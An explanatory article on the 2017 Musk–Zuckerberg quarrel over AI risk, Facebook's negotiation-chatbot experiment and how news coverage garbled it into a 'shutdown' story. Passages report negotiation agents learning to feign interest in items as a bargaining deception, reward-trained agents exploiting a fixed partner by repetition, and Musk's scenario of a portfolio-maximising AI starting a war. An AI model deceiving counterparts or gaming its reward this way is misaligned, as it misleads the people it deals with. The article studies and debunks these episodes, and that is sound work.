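# The 2017 Facebook chatbot "own language" story and the Musk–Zuckerberg argument about AI

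## What Musk and Zuckerberg said about AI in July 2017

At the end of July 2017, news sites linked two separate stories about artificial intelligence. In the first, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, had called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had replied that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". The second was a report that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language, which many outlets presented as a sign that Musk was right. The chatbots came from the company's AI laboratory, Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), which had published its experiment in mid-June, about a month before Musk and Zuckerberg's argument began. They were dialogue agents, programs trained to reach a goal through conversation, in this case a good deal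 in a negotiation.

The argument lasted ten days, and neither man addressed the other directly. Musk spoke to governors, Zuckerberg answered a stranger's question while cooking, and Musk then replied to someone else's tweet.

### Musk and the governors, 15 July

On Saturday 15 July, Musk took questions at a meeting of the US National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Sandoval was grinning, but Musk was serious, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk opened by saying that he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI" and that people should be "really concerned about it". He thought they were not yet concerned because the danger seemed "so ethereal", and that they would not know how to react until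 they saw robots killing people in the street. He later turned to jobs, saying that robots would "do everything better than us", that transport would be among the first kinds of work to go, and that he was not sure what to do about it.

Musk then argued mostly about when to regulate AI. He said governments normally regulate an industry late. A number of bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. He considered this bad but tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because accidents harmed some people without threatening society as a whole. He thought AI was different because it was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". If the first really serious accident might destroy civilization, regulating after it would be too late. He concluded that AI is a rare case in which governments should be "proactive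 in regulation, instead of reactive".

Musk also argued that competition drives companies to race to build AI. A company that holds back while its competitor goes ahead will lose ("they will crush you"), and its shareholders will ask why it is not moving faster. So even executives who would like everyone to slow down cannot do so alone, and only a regulator with power over "all the teams in the game" can make them pause and show that their systems are safe. Once the regulators are satisfied, "then you can go". Someone who thinks his warnings about civilisation are overblown could still accept this argument, because the same logic applies to any hazard that is expensive to guard against.

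Musk called regulation "pretty irksome" and said he was against too much of it. He pointed out that his own companies were regulated, Tesla by the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, and SpaceX by the Federal Aviation Administration. He said an ordinary person would answer "Hell no" if asked whether to abolish the aviation agency and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

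Musk did not explain to Sandoval how or when AI would bring civilisation down. The nearest thing to a mechanism is an example he gave the governors, which *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) reports was like one he had used in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the documentary version, an investment fund tells an AI to do nothing but maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might then bet against consumer stocks, buy defence stocks "and start a war". Vanian described this as AI "used unethically", which rather misses the point, because nobody in the example wants a war. The fund gives an ordinary instruction, and the harm comes from a system that carries it out without the limits a person would have taken for granted.

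Musk's most widely repeated line was that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which Morris (2017) reported the same afternoon in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. Neither that phrase nor the investment example is in e-Discovery Team's transcript, so Musk probably said both at another point in the session. In the transcript, he calls AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", which is about as strong.

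### Zuckerberg's livestream, 23 July

Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg streamed on Facebook Live for more than an hour from his backyard in Palo Alto, California, while he smoked a brisket. He took viewers' questions on barbecue, family rituals, philanthropy and technology. About fifty minutes in, he read out a question about AI, according to Clifford in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. The viewer had watched "a recent interview with Elon Musk" and reported that "his largest fear for future was AI". The viewer asked what Zuckerberg thought and how AI could affect the world.

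Zuckerberg said he had "pretty strong opinions on this". IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* gives the fuller wording, in which he said he was an optimist in general: "I think you can build things and the world gets better." He said he was especially optimistic about AI. In the passage that made the news, he said he did not understand "people who are naysayers and try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called it "really negative" and added, "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible".

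The rest of Zuckerberg's answer got less attention, though it contains his reasons. Axios quoted his forecast that "in the next five to 10 years" AI would bring "so many improvements in the quality of our lives". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk Trade Jabs Over AI* (Moscaritolo, 2017) gave the fullest account of these improvements. Zuckerberg said AI was already helping doctors to diagnose diseases and match patients with the drugs they needed, and that self-driving cars were "going to be safer than people driving cars". He had a hard time seeing why anyone would want to slow this down. He said that whoever argues against AI is "arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents" and against better diagnosis for the sick, and added, "I just don't see how in good conscience some people can do that."

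Zuckerberg did include a caution. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) quotes him as saying that technology "can generally always be used for good and bad", and that "you need to be careful about how you build it", what you build, and how people will use it. So he was claiming that the people building AI could manage its risks by taking care, and that dramatic warnings did harm of their own.

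Zuckerberg did not name Musk in his answer. Vanian noticed this at the time, but most reporters wrote as though Zuckerberg had. CTV News, for example, wrote that Zuckerberg had suggested Musk was "irresponsible" for highlighting the dangers. That is a reasonable inference, since Zuckerberg had read Musk's name aloud moments before and gave no sign of exempting him. Still, Zuckerberg criticised a group of people and a style of warning, and the quarrel came to look personal partly because of the way the viewer framed the question and the way headline writers presented the answer.

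### The tweet and the post, 25 July

On Tuesday 25 July, Musk replied to a tweet linking to a Biz Journals article about the livestream: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Musk had 10.6 million followers, according to Samuelson (2017), *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, which was online by 8:30 a.m. Eastern time that day.

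Musk gave no argument in the tweet. He referred to a private conversation that nobody else could check, and did not say what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. Another user reasonably told him that he should set out strong arguments for the sceptics in a well-written blog piece. Musk replied, "Movie on the subject coming soon…" The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017) took this to mean that he had discussed the issue at length in a forthcoming film, and noted that he gave neither a title nor a date.

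That evening Zuckerberg published a Facebook post that did not mention Musk. According to its archive entry, *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award* (Zuckerberg, 2017), the post was about a prize for the company's researchers. Vanian reported that Zuckerberg also wrote about what AI might do for healthcare and self-driving cars. The prize came from what Zuckerberg called a "top computer vision conference" (computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images). Vanian read the post as a hint to Musk that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. The timing makes that plausible, though Zuckerberg might have congratulated the team anyway.

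The paper was almost certainly *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2017), by Gao Huang, Zhuang Liu, Laurens van der Maaten and Kilian Weinberger. It was one of two best paper award winners listed by CVPR (2017), the computer vision conference held that month, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, carries it on its research site. A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers, and traditionally each layer passes its output only to the next. Huang and colleagues connected every layer to all the layers after it, so a network with L layers has L(L+1)/2 direct connections instead of L, or 5,050 instead of 100 for a hundred layers. These shorter paths make very deep networks easier to train and more accurate. The paper is evidence that Facebook employed people who understood the technology very well, but it has no bearing on Musk's question of whether some later and much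 more capable system would be safe.

### What they disagreed about

Musk and Zuckerberg were mostly talking about different things. Musk described a future danger too great to handle by ordinary trial and error, and what governments should do before it arrived. Zuckerberg was talking about the next five to ten years, when he thought AI would save lives by helping sick people and preventing car crashes, and about the harm that alarm could do to this work. A person could believe both that AI will improve medicine within a decade and that it could later end in catastrophe.

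Musk and Zuckerberg both used car accidents to make opposing arguments about AI. Musk cited them as an example of a harm that society survives, and that regulators can therefore learn from slowly, while Zuckerberg cited them as a harm that AI could prevent.

One real point of conflict was the harm that delay could cause. Musk wanted companies to pause until they had shown that their systems were safe. If Zuckerberg was right about cars and diagnosis, people who might have lived would die during that pause. In his remarks to Sandoval, Musk did not weigh those deaths against the danger he feared, and Zuckerberg did not account for the possible catastrophe. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood, but neither man gave a figure for either.

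They also differed over who should be responsible for caution. Zuckerberg said builders should think about what they make. Musk argued that builders can't be relied on to do this, however well they mean, because careful companies lose to careless competitors. Zuckerberg did not address that argument on the livestream, but the viewer had not asked about it and he was answering off the cuff. Musk's point about competition seems the strongest he made that month, and it does not depend on the scenario of robots in the street.

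Zuckerberg's phrase "arguing against AI" also describes Musk's position poorly. Musk had asked for something like an aviation agency for AI, and as Vanian pointed out, Tesla's self-driving cars depended on progress in machine learning as much as Facebook's recommendations did. But many specialists were on Zuckerberg's side. Vanian quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, who had told *Wired* that many in the field had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI" and that none of it had "made a dent". His remark is some evidence of what experts thought in 2017, but like Musk's tweet, it doesn't make an argument.

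Neither man is known to have mentioned FAIR's negotiation agents. They do not come up in Musk's exchange with Sandoval or in his tweet, which gives no examples. The examples that reporters took from Zuckerberg's answer are all about medicine and driving, and the prize he celebrated on July 25 was for work on images. Facebook's experiment was public throughout the argument, so either man could have cited it.

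### Where they stood in 2025 and 2026

Nine years later, Musk and Zuckerberg still disagree about AI, though both now expect far more of it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter that made "personal superintelligence" Meta's goal, meaning AI beyond human ability that each person directs towards their own ends. He expanded on it in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* dates to 10 August 2026. In it he accepts that the challenges will probably be greater than any in our lifetimes, but is surprised that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom", and sees the danger mainly in concentrated power. Musk, in the interview summarised in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would be in control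 in ten. He thought AI's momentum could not be stopped, and proposed that rival labs review each other's models for a week or two before release, partly to signal when governments need to step in. This is a lighter arrangement than the regulator he had asked the governors for. Yet when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, Musk replied "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in an article of that title. Zuckerberg declined to join the call. Three days later, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without calling on anyone else to do the same. He also argued that customers will not want agents that ignore their wishes, and that labs will face liability if their models cause harm, which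 comes close to answering what Musk had told the governors about competition.

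## What the Facebook negotiation experiment did and found

News sites linked the Musk–Zuckerberg argument to an experiment in bargaining over imaginary books, hats and balls. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted to build a program that could learn to negotiate with people in ordinary English from example conversations instead of hand-written rules. Negotiation suited the study because it takes both language and planning, and because success is easy to measure in points.

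### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items. Each player also sees a private list of how many points a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The lists differ, but the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

The players take turns typing messages until one signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the split they think they agreed on. Each player scores the value of the items they got if the entries match, and zero if they conflict. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

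In one example from Lewis and colleagues' paper, two players had to divide three books, two hats and a ball. The first player got 3 points for each hat and 1 point for each book or the ball. The second got 2 points for each book or the ball and 1 point for each hat. The first player asked for all the books and hats, the second asked for one book as well as the ball, and the first agreed. The first player scored 8 points and the second scored 4.

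The score depends only on the final entries. The messages help the players make those entries match, but the messages' grammar and truth don't affect the score.

To get examples, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents per negotiation and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They collected 5,808 dialogues, with an average length of six or seven turns. The workers reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues and averaged 6.0 points.

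### Imitating people

The first stage was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Each human dialogue supplied two examples, one from each player's side. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. It received the pool and its own values as six numbers, and learned to predict each next word of the conversation. Another part of the model learned to predict the final split.

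This produced fluent agents that gave in too easily. When the imitation agent negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data, and nearly all the rest were good English. As an example of giving in too easily, Lewis's slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, show a partner announcing "I'll take everything" and the agent replying "Sounds good to me!"

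One reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counter-offer. Each particular counter-offer is therefore less probable than a plain "deal", so a model that produces probable messages leans towards accepting. Supervised training doesn't correct this, because it favours messages that people would have typed, whether or not they win points.

### Training for points

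The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and makes the outputs that led to a higher score more likely. The score is called the reward, and here it was the number of points the agent won in the deal. The agent started as a copy of the imitation model and practised in 4,086 simulated negotiations. After each one, the training procedure gave every word the agent had produced a credit:

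credit for a word = γ^(T−t) × (points won − running average)

Here t is the word's position in the conversation and T is the conversation's length. The discount γ (gamma) is 0.95, so words near the end get more credit than words near the start. The running average is the agent's mean score so far, so the credit is positive after a better deal than usual and negative after a worse one.

Facebook explained when it announced the work that the reward is passed back through every word the agent produced. If the average score is 5 and the agent wins 8 points, the last word gets a credit of 3 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.1. If the final entries conflict, the agent scores zero and the same two words get −5 and about −1.8. Training then makes words with positive credit more likely in similar situations, and words with negative credit less likely.

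The formula has no term for good English or brevity. A garbled message that leads to an 8-point deal earns as much as a well-written one. The formula uses T only to measure how far each word is from the end, and the agent loses no points for a long message.

### How the English drifted

If both agents learn in this way, nothing keeps them using English. They start with it because they first learned by imitating people, but they choose words partly at random, so odd phrasings turn up. Suppose one agent produces "i want hats hats hats", the other enters a split that gives the first agent the hats, and their entries match. If the first agent's score is above average, every word in its message becomes more likely, including the two extra ones. If the other agent also did well, it becomes more likely to answer that phrasing with a matching split, so the phrase is more likely to work the next time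 it appears. Over thousands of negotiations, any wording that still leads to matching entries and a good score can become common, however strange it looks to a person.

This movement away from ordinary human language is now called language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues describe agents that "slowly lose syntactic and semantic properties of language" when they train only to complete a task. The agents can lose both grammar and the usual meanings of words. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes the drift to two agents learning at once, which lets them settle into habits that suit the pair but differ from what people learn.

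Lewis and colleagues described the drift in one sentence, reporting that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language", and gave this as their reason for changing the training method. They did not measure the runs in which both agents learned, and their paper includes no sample of the output. Lewis showed some samples on his slides, including "balls have a ball to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times, and a message that was almost entirely full stops. These samples look much like the Bob and Alice transcript, the garbled exchange that news stories later quoted.

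A later experiment, reported in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), did measure drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela used two translation programs, one from French to English and the other from English to German. They trained the first with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its English helped the second produce the right German. Because they had human translations of every sentence, they could score both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation out of 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One version of the first program often wrote "punk" instead of "child", but the second still produced the correct German word.

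The English messages also grew very long, because the first program was not rewarded for ending them and tended to repeat the same word. Lee and colleagues had to cap the length of the messages. A reward that doesn't favour short messages can be expected to produce this behaviour, and may also explain the repetition on Lewis's slides.

Most of the improvement did not require drift. When Lee and colleagues left the first program unchanged and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37, about three-quarters of the gain. When they trained both but also rewarded natural English and a match between the message and a picture of the scene, the score reached 28.08, higher than in the runs where the language could drift freely. Translation is a different task from bargaining, and these programs' rewards did not conflict, but the results still count against assuming that agents drift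 because strange language works better than English.

### Keeping the agents in English

Lewis and colleagues used two remedies. First, they trained only one agent during reinforcement learning and kept its partner fixed as the original imitation model. The partner had learned only from human dialogues and could not adapt to new phrasings, so a message far from English would probably confuse it and lead to conflicting entries and a score of zero. Second, they made one supervised update after every four reinforcement updates, which pulled the learning agent back towards the language of the human dialogues.

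The remedies worked well, though not perfectly. The researchers measured the trained agent's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better. On test dialogues, it rose from 5.47 for the imitation agent to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this small increase need not mean worse English, because an agent that bargains harder will also choose different things to say.

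Keeping the partner fixed was not enough on its own to make the agent negotiate like a person. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, ran Facebook's code with a fixed partner but without the supervised updates. The agent learned to choose an offer and keep repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball". The fixed partner often gave in after a few rounds of this, so reinforcement learning rewarded the repetition. People rated how human the agent's behaviour seemed at 1.7 out of 5, against 3.8 for the imitation agent and 4.6 for other people, and only 33% of its negotiations ended in a deal. Its sentences were still English, so this failure is different from developing a private code.

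Two of the original researchers, Yarats and Lewis (2017), soon proposed a better remedy in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. They traced the problem to the model's use of the same parameters to decide what to ask for and how to word it, which meant that rewarding a good demand also changed the model's grammar. Their new model first chose a plan for the message and then put it into words, and reinforcement learning changed only the choice of plan. They also measured the trade-off between scores and language quality, which the first paper had not done. Training every parameter for points could produce high scores but poor language, while training only the planning part raised scores and kept the language close to human. The new agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained by the older method.

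The order of training matters too. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared several training schedules in two simpler communication games. Agents did best when they learned from all the human-language examples first and then practised with each other. Lewis and colleagues had also started with human examples, but their agents kept returning to those examples later in training.

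In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5, a much stronger language model from OpenAI, play a slightly modified version of the Facebook game against a copy of itself. After each round they retrained the model on the dialogues that had scored above average, and both players then used the retrained version. In the main experiments they gave it no human examples of the game. Its average score against people still rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in ten rounds. Nearly all of the improvement came from completing more deals, so the model had learned to play the game properly more than to bargain well. It kept negotiating in readable English, though with a smaller vocabulary. Liao and colleagues suggested that better language models may resist drift, but also that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to appear.

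### Planning ahead with rollouts

The Facebook researchers' second way to improve their agents, called dialogue rollouts, changed how an agent chose its messages during a conversation without changing the model itself. Before each turn, the agent generated 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulated the rest of the negotiation five times and averaged the points it would win, giving less weight to a split that the partner seemed unlikely to enter as well. It then sent the candidate with the highest average.

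In an illustration by Lewis and colleagues, the partner offers one book and wants everything else. If the agent replies "Great deal, thanks!", it earns 1 point in both simulated endings. If it insists on all three hats, the partner gives in completely in one simulation, for 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, for 6. Insisting averages 7.5 points, so the agent refuses the offer. An agent that only imitated people might well have accepted it.

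### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents in negotiations with Mechanical Turk workers. Few workers seemed to realise that their partner was a program, so the agents in this test wrote passable English. The table gives the agent's average score first and the person's second.

| Agent | Score, all talks | Score, agreed deals only | Talks agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
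| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts was the best at beating its opponents and the only one that outscored people. It averaged 8 points when it reached a deal, but it did so in only 57.2% of negotiations. Failed negotiations counted as zero, so its overall average was slightly below the imitation agent's. It outscored people mainly because they averaged only 4.2 points against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitation agent.

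Rollouts without reinforcement learning earned the most points, averaging 5.2. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the average from 4.7 to 4.3. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning improved negotiation with people holds for points in agreed deals and for the gap between the agent's and opponent's scores, but not for total points.

The same methods did far better against a simulated opponent. The combined agent outscored the imitation agent 8.3 to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. The imitation agent tended to yield if the other side kept rephrasing one demand, whereas people often chose no deal and zero points over giving in. In one exchange on Lewis's slides, the agent sent "I will take the balls and hat" four times while its partner asked whether it was reading the messages. Agents also often opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer, which frustrated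 people.

### Feigned interest in books

The most sinister-sounding finding was that the agents had learned to deceive. Lewis and colleagues illustrated it with a negotiation between an agent and a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, while the ball and each hat were worth 2 points apiece.

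The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused. The agent then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10, having given up four books that were worthless to it. The person got the books and the ball, worth 6 points.

Lewis and colleagues interpreted this as feigned interest in the books, which let the agent appear to compromise later. They wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The training and planning methods could produce such a tactic, because an agent loses no points for an excessive opening demand that it later drops, and rollouts will favour such a demand whenever the simulated partner then settles for less.

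This is a rather mild example of deceit, though. The agent asked for more than it needed, as people often do when they haggle, but it never said that it valued the books. The plainest falsehood came from the person, who turned down the first offer by saying that the ball was worth nothing to them. The deal also produced 16 points in total, the most that any split could have.

The paper reports "numerous cases" of this kind but gives no count, and it doesn't give a rate for the imitation agent, so it is hard to tell how much deception the training for points added. In their version of the game, Liao and colleagues found that the share of false or inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% as GPT-3.5 practised. That share included both lies about values and mistakes, such as proposing a split of items that were not in the pool. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes at the start, so much of the fall may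 be due to fewer mistakes rather than fewer lies.

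## How news coverage joined the two stories

News sites took about five weeks to turn Facebook's bargaining experiment into a story about a shutdown, and roughly another week to connect it to Musk and Zuckerberg's argument about AI. Most writers worked from other articles instead of the research, and many changed the story a little, though Facebook itself made the first change.

### Facebook's blog post and The Atlantic, June

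Lewis and colleagues wrote in their paper only that training both agents "led to divergence from human language". When Facebook announced the work on its engineering blog on 14 June, it kept that phrase and added "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The addition implied that the agents had made something new for a purpose, whereas divergence could simply mean that their English got worse. In the same post, Facebook explained how the laboratory had already dealt with the problem.

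Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic based her article *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language* on the added clause. She attributed it to "the researchers", so her readers would naturally have taken it for a finding in the paper. She was more delighted than worried. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), which shared her article with poets on 16 June, quotes her calling the clause "a buried line" that should fill people with "wonder and awe". The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) followed three days later, hedging the claim with "well, kinda" and calling the language "mostly gibberish".

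LaFrance's second article contained the Bob and Alice transcript. In Nextgov's republished version, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, Bob begins "i can i i everything else" and Alice answers that balls "have zero to me to me to me". A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. She asked Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, whether this might be the start of a lasting new kind of language, and he answered "Probably not". By 20 June, commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log were arguing about whether the word "language" applied at all, under the post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017).

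LaFrance wrote that many readers had responded to her first article with "trepidatious wonder" and wanted to know whether machines with a private language were terrifying. But she told them that the researchers "had to tweak their model", which is roughly what happened, and she did not suggest that Facebook had switched anything off.

### "Then they stopped it", 14 July

Mark Wilson revived the story on 14 July in Fast Co. Design, the design site of the business magazine Fast Company, under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The first sentence below the headline reported that Facebook's researchers had realised their bots were chattering in a new language, and the second was "Then they stopped it." The next morning, a user copied both sentences into MetaFilter's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017).

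The word "it" came to matter a great deal, because Wilson could have meant the chattering, the language or the bots. He had interviewed two of the researchers, Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra, and his article made the meaning fairly clear by reporting that Facebook chose to make the bots use plain English because it wanted them to talk to people. But somebody who read only the top of the page could easily conclude that Facebook had stopped the bots.

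The fact-checking site Snopes, which quotes Wilson's article at length, found "nary a hint of dystopian fear-mongering" in it. That seems generous, because the headline asked whether people should intervene, and a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) imagined AIs that "gossip out of our earshot" while humanity has no clue what they are saying. Wilson weighed this against the benefits of devices that could talk to each other easily, so the article was not really a scare story, but it contained material that could be used in one.

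By 16 July, a week before Zuckerberg's livestream, Slashdot users were already comparing the chatbots to AIs in science fiction films, as headlines later did. One user imagined the American and Russian defence systems talking to each other in their own language. Another wanted AIs to invent languages only in isolated laboratories, and thought that allowing it elsewhere was "very likely a step toward Skynet", the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Several recalled *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which two defence computers start communicating in mathematics that people can't follow. Many of the users were joking. Wilson's article had come out the day before Musk spoke to the governors.

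### Digital Journal and the word "shut down"

The explicit shutdown claim appears in Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, which cites Wilson's article. Digital Journal replaced the ambiguous phrase "stopped it" with "shut down AI", which was the wrong reading. The article also reported that Facebook's researchers had "recently noticed" the AI giving up on English, without mentioning that the work had been public since June. Near the end, it warned that there was "not yet enough evidence" to tell whether such languages could let machines "overrule their operators". The page's web address still contains an earlier headline that mentioned Skynet.

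The page has no date, which matters because a story that began before 23 July can't have been a response to Zuckerberg. The site's article numbers help to date it. A later-numbered piece, Digital Journal's *DeepMind creates ‘imaginative’ AI that can create and plan*, describes a blog post that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had published "this week", and DeepMind (2017) dates the post to Thursday 20 July. If the numbers follow the order of publication, the Facebook story was up by the weekend of 22–23 July, before the livestream or at the latest on the same day.

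This isn't proof, because Digital Journal may have numbered articles when a writer opened a draft. The Facebook page also links to the DeepMind piece, so either an editor added the link later or the Facebook story came out second. But the Facebook story's text fits the earlier date. It mentions Musk only as the founder of OpenAI, another laboratory whose bots had developed ways of signalling to each other, and it doesn't mention Zuckerberg.

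An early version probably did mention losing control. On 28 July EEJournal (2017), an electronics site, carried a three-sentence summary under the same headline. According to its third sentence, the system was shut down because it had "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". A blog copy from the same month, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), has almost the same first two sentences but a milder third, in which the researchers acted when they "realized the AI was no longer using English". Somebody rewrote that sentence, and the alarming version probably came first, because an editor who noticed that Wilson had given a quite different reason would have had cause to soften it. The copies don't show which version is older.

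### Musk and Zuckerberg enter the story

From 27 July the shutdown claim spread quickly. A round-up that day included LAist's *A.I. Bots At Facebook Developed Their Own Language, Before Researchers Stopped Them*. The next day, IFLScience joked in *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* that the AI was so good at its job "that the plug was pulled". Musk was not essential to the claim's spread. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow*, based on Digital Journal, doesn't mention him but has a Skynet joke under the headline and a passage on "what spooked the researchers".

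Other writers, however, had just covered the argument between the two billionaires, and they used the story of Facebook's chatbots to continue it. In *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, Thubron of the technology site TechSpot embedded Musk's tweet of 25 July and wrote that the incident appeared to suggest he "could have a point". The rest of the article is much calmer. Thubron explained the repeated words as a way of counting items, said this was not a first step towards wiping out humanity, and ended by giving the real reason for the change, which was that the researchers wanted bots that could communicate with people.

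Tech Times was less careful on Sunday 30 July. The address of its story, preserved in a forum post titled *AI Shut Down After it Invents its Own Language*, includes the words "system shut down before it evolves into Skynet". The Santiago Times appears to have carried the same text, since its article contains, word for word, a sentence that other outlets quoted from Tech Times. According to this version, Facebook "had to pull the plug" because "things got out of hand", and "perhaps Tesla CEO Elon Musk is right". The article relies on Musk's warning to the governors and does not mention Zuckerberg.

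Two other writers used the story against Zuckerberg instead. In *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, Tracy of the Daily Dot cited Tech Times and wrote that the incident came "just a few days after" Zuckerberg had criticised AI naysayers, and that his company was now in a "Terminator-esque situation". In Tracy's account, Facebook got the bots speaking English again before it decided to find out whether they could negotiate, although the odd language had come from negotiation practice.

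*Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language* (Wehner, 2017), an article for the technology site BGR, went furthest. Wehner reported that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system" because nobody could understand how or why the bots were communicating. He named no source for the engineers' panic in his headline. He then recalled Zuckerberg's clash with Musk and suggested that Zuckerberg might now "change his tune a bit".

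By Monday 31 July, even a sceptical piece could open with a stock reference to Musk. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) began with the remark that Facebook seemed to know its stuff about AI "despite what Elon Musk might think". British newspapers also covered the story. A BBC article of 1 August, republished as Citi 97.3 FM's *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017), opened with the joke that the newspapers had a scoop, and quoted the Mirror's headline about an expert who considered robot intelligence dangerous. In Australia, Seven News called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency".

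Snopes thought it "probably not a coincidence" that Musk's warning and the chatbot story were both among the most popular news of July. The timing partly supports this, since the biggest wave of coverage came a few days after the tweet. But the shutdown claim probably came first, and PC Gamer covered the story without mentioning Musk, so the Musk–Zuckerberg argument seems to have amplified the story rather than caused it.

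### "Just days after"

The joined story depended on the chatbot incident following the argument, or at least being recent, and several outlets reported that it was. The most widely copied example came from the Indian news agency IANS. Its story, as published in Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, says the incident "took place just days after a verbal spat" between the two men. The same article dates the researchers' discovery to June. That passage follows The Next Web's report of 19 June almost word for word, including the phrase "deviate from the scripted norms", so whoever assembled the article had a correct date from one source and a wrong one from another, and printed both.

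India TV's *Facebook shuts AI system after bots create own language humans can't understand* (2017) ran the agency's story on 31 July and added a mistake in a photo caption, which attributed the phrase "things got out of hand" to Facebook. The phrase was a Tech Times writer's colourful summary, but the caption made it look like an admission by the company.

Wehner gave the most precise date, "the events of this weekend", but it was also the least accurate. Fox News republished his article with a September date, but other journalists were quoting its headline on 31 July, so he must have meant the weekend of 29 and 30 July. Nothing is known to have happened to Facebook's agents on those two days, although more websites wrote about them. A chief executive named Taylor excerpted an Epoch Times version for financial advisers, with the comment "Maybe Elon Musk is right". According to that version,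 the incident had come to light in early July, which was closer but still some weeks late.

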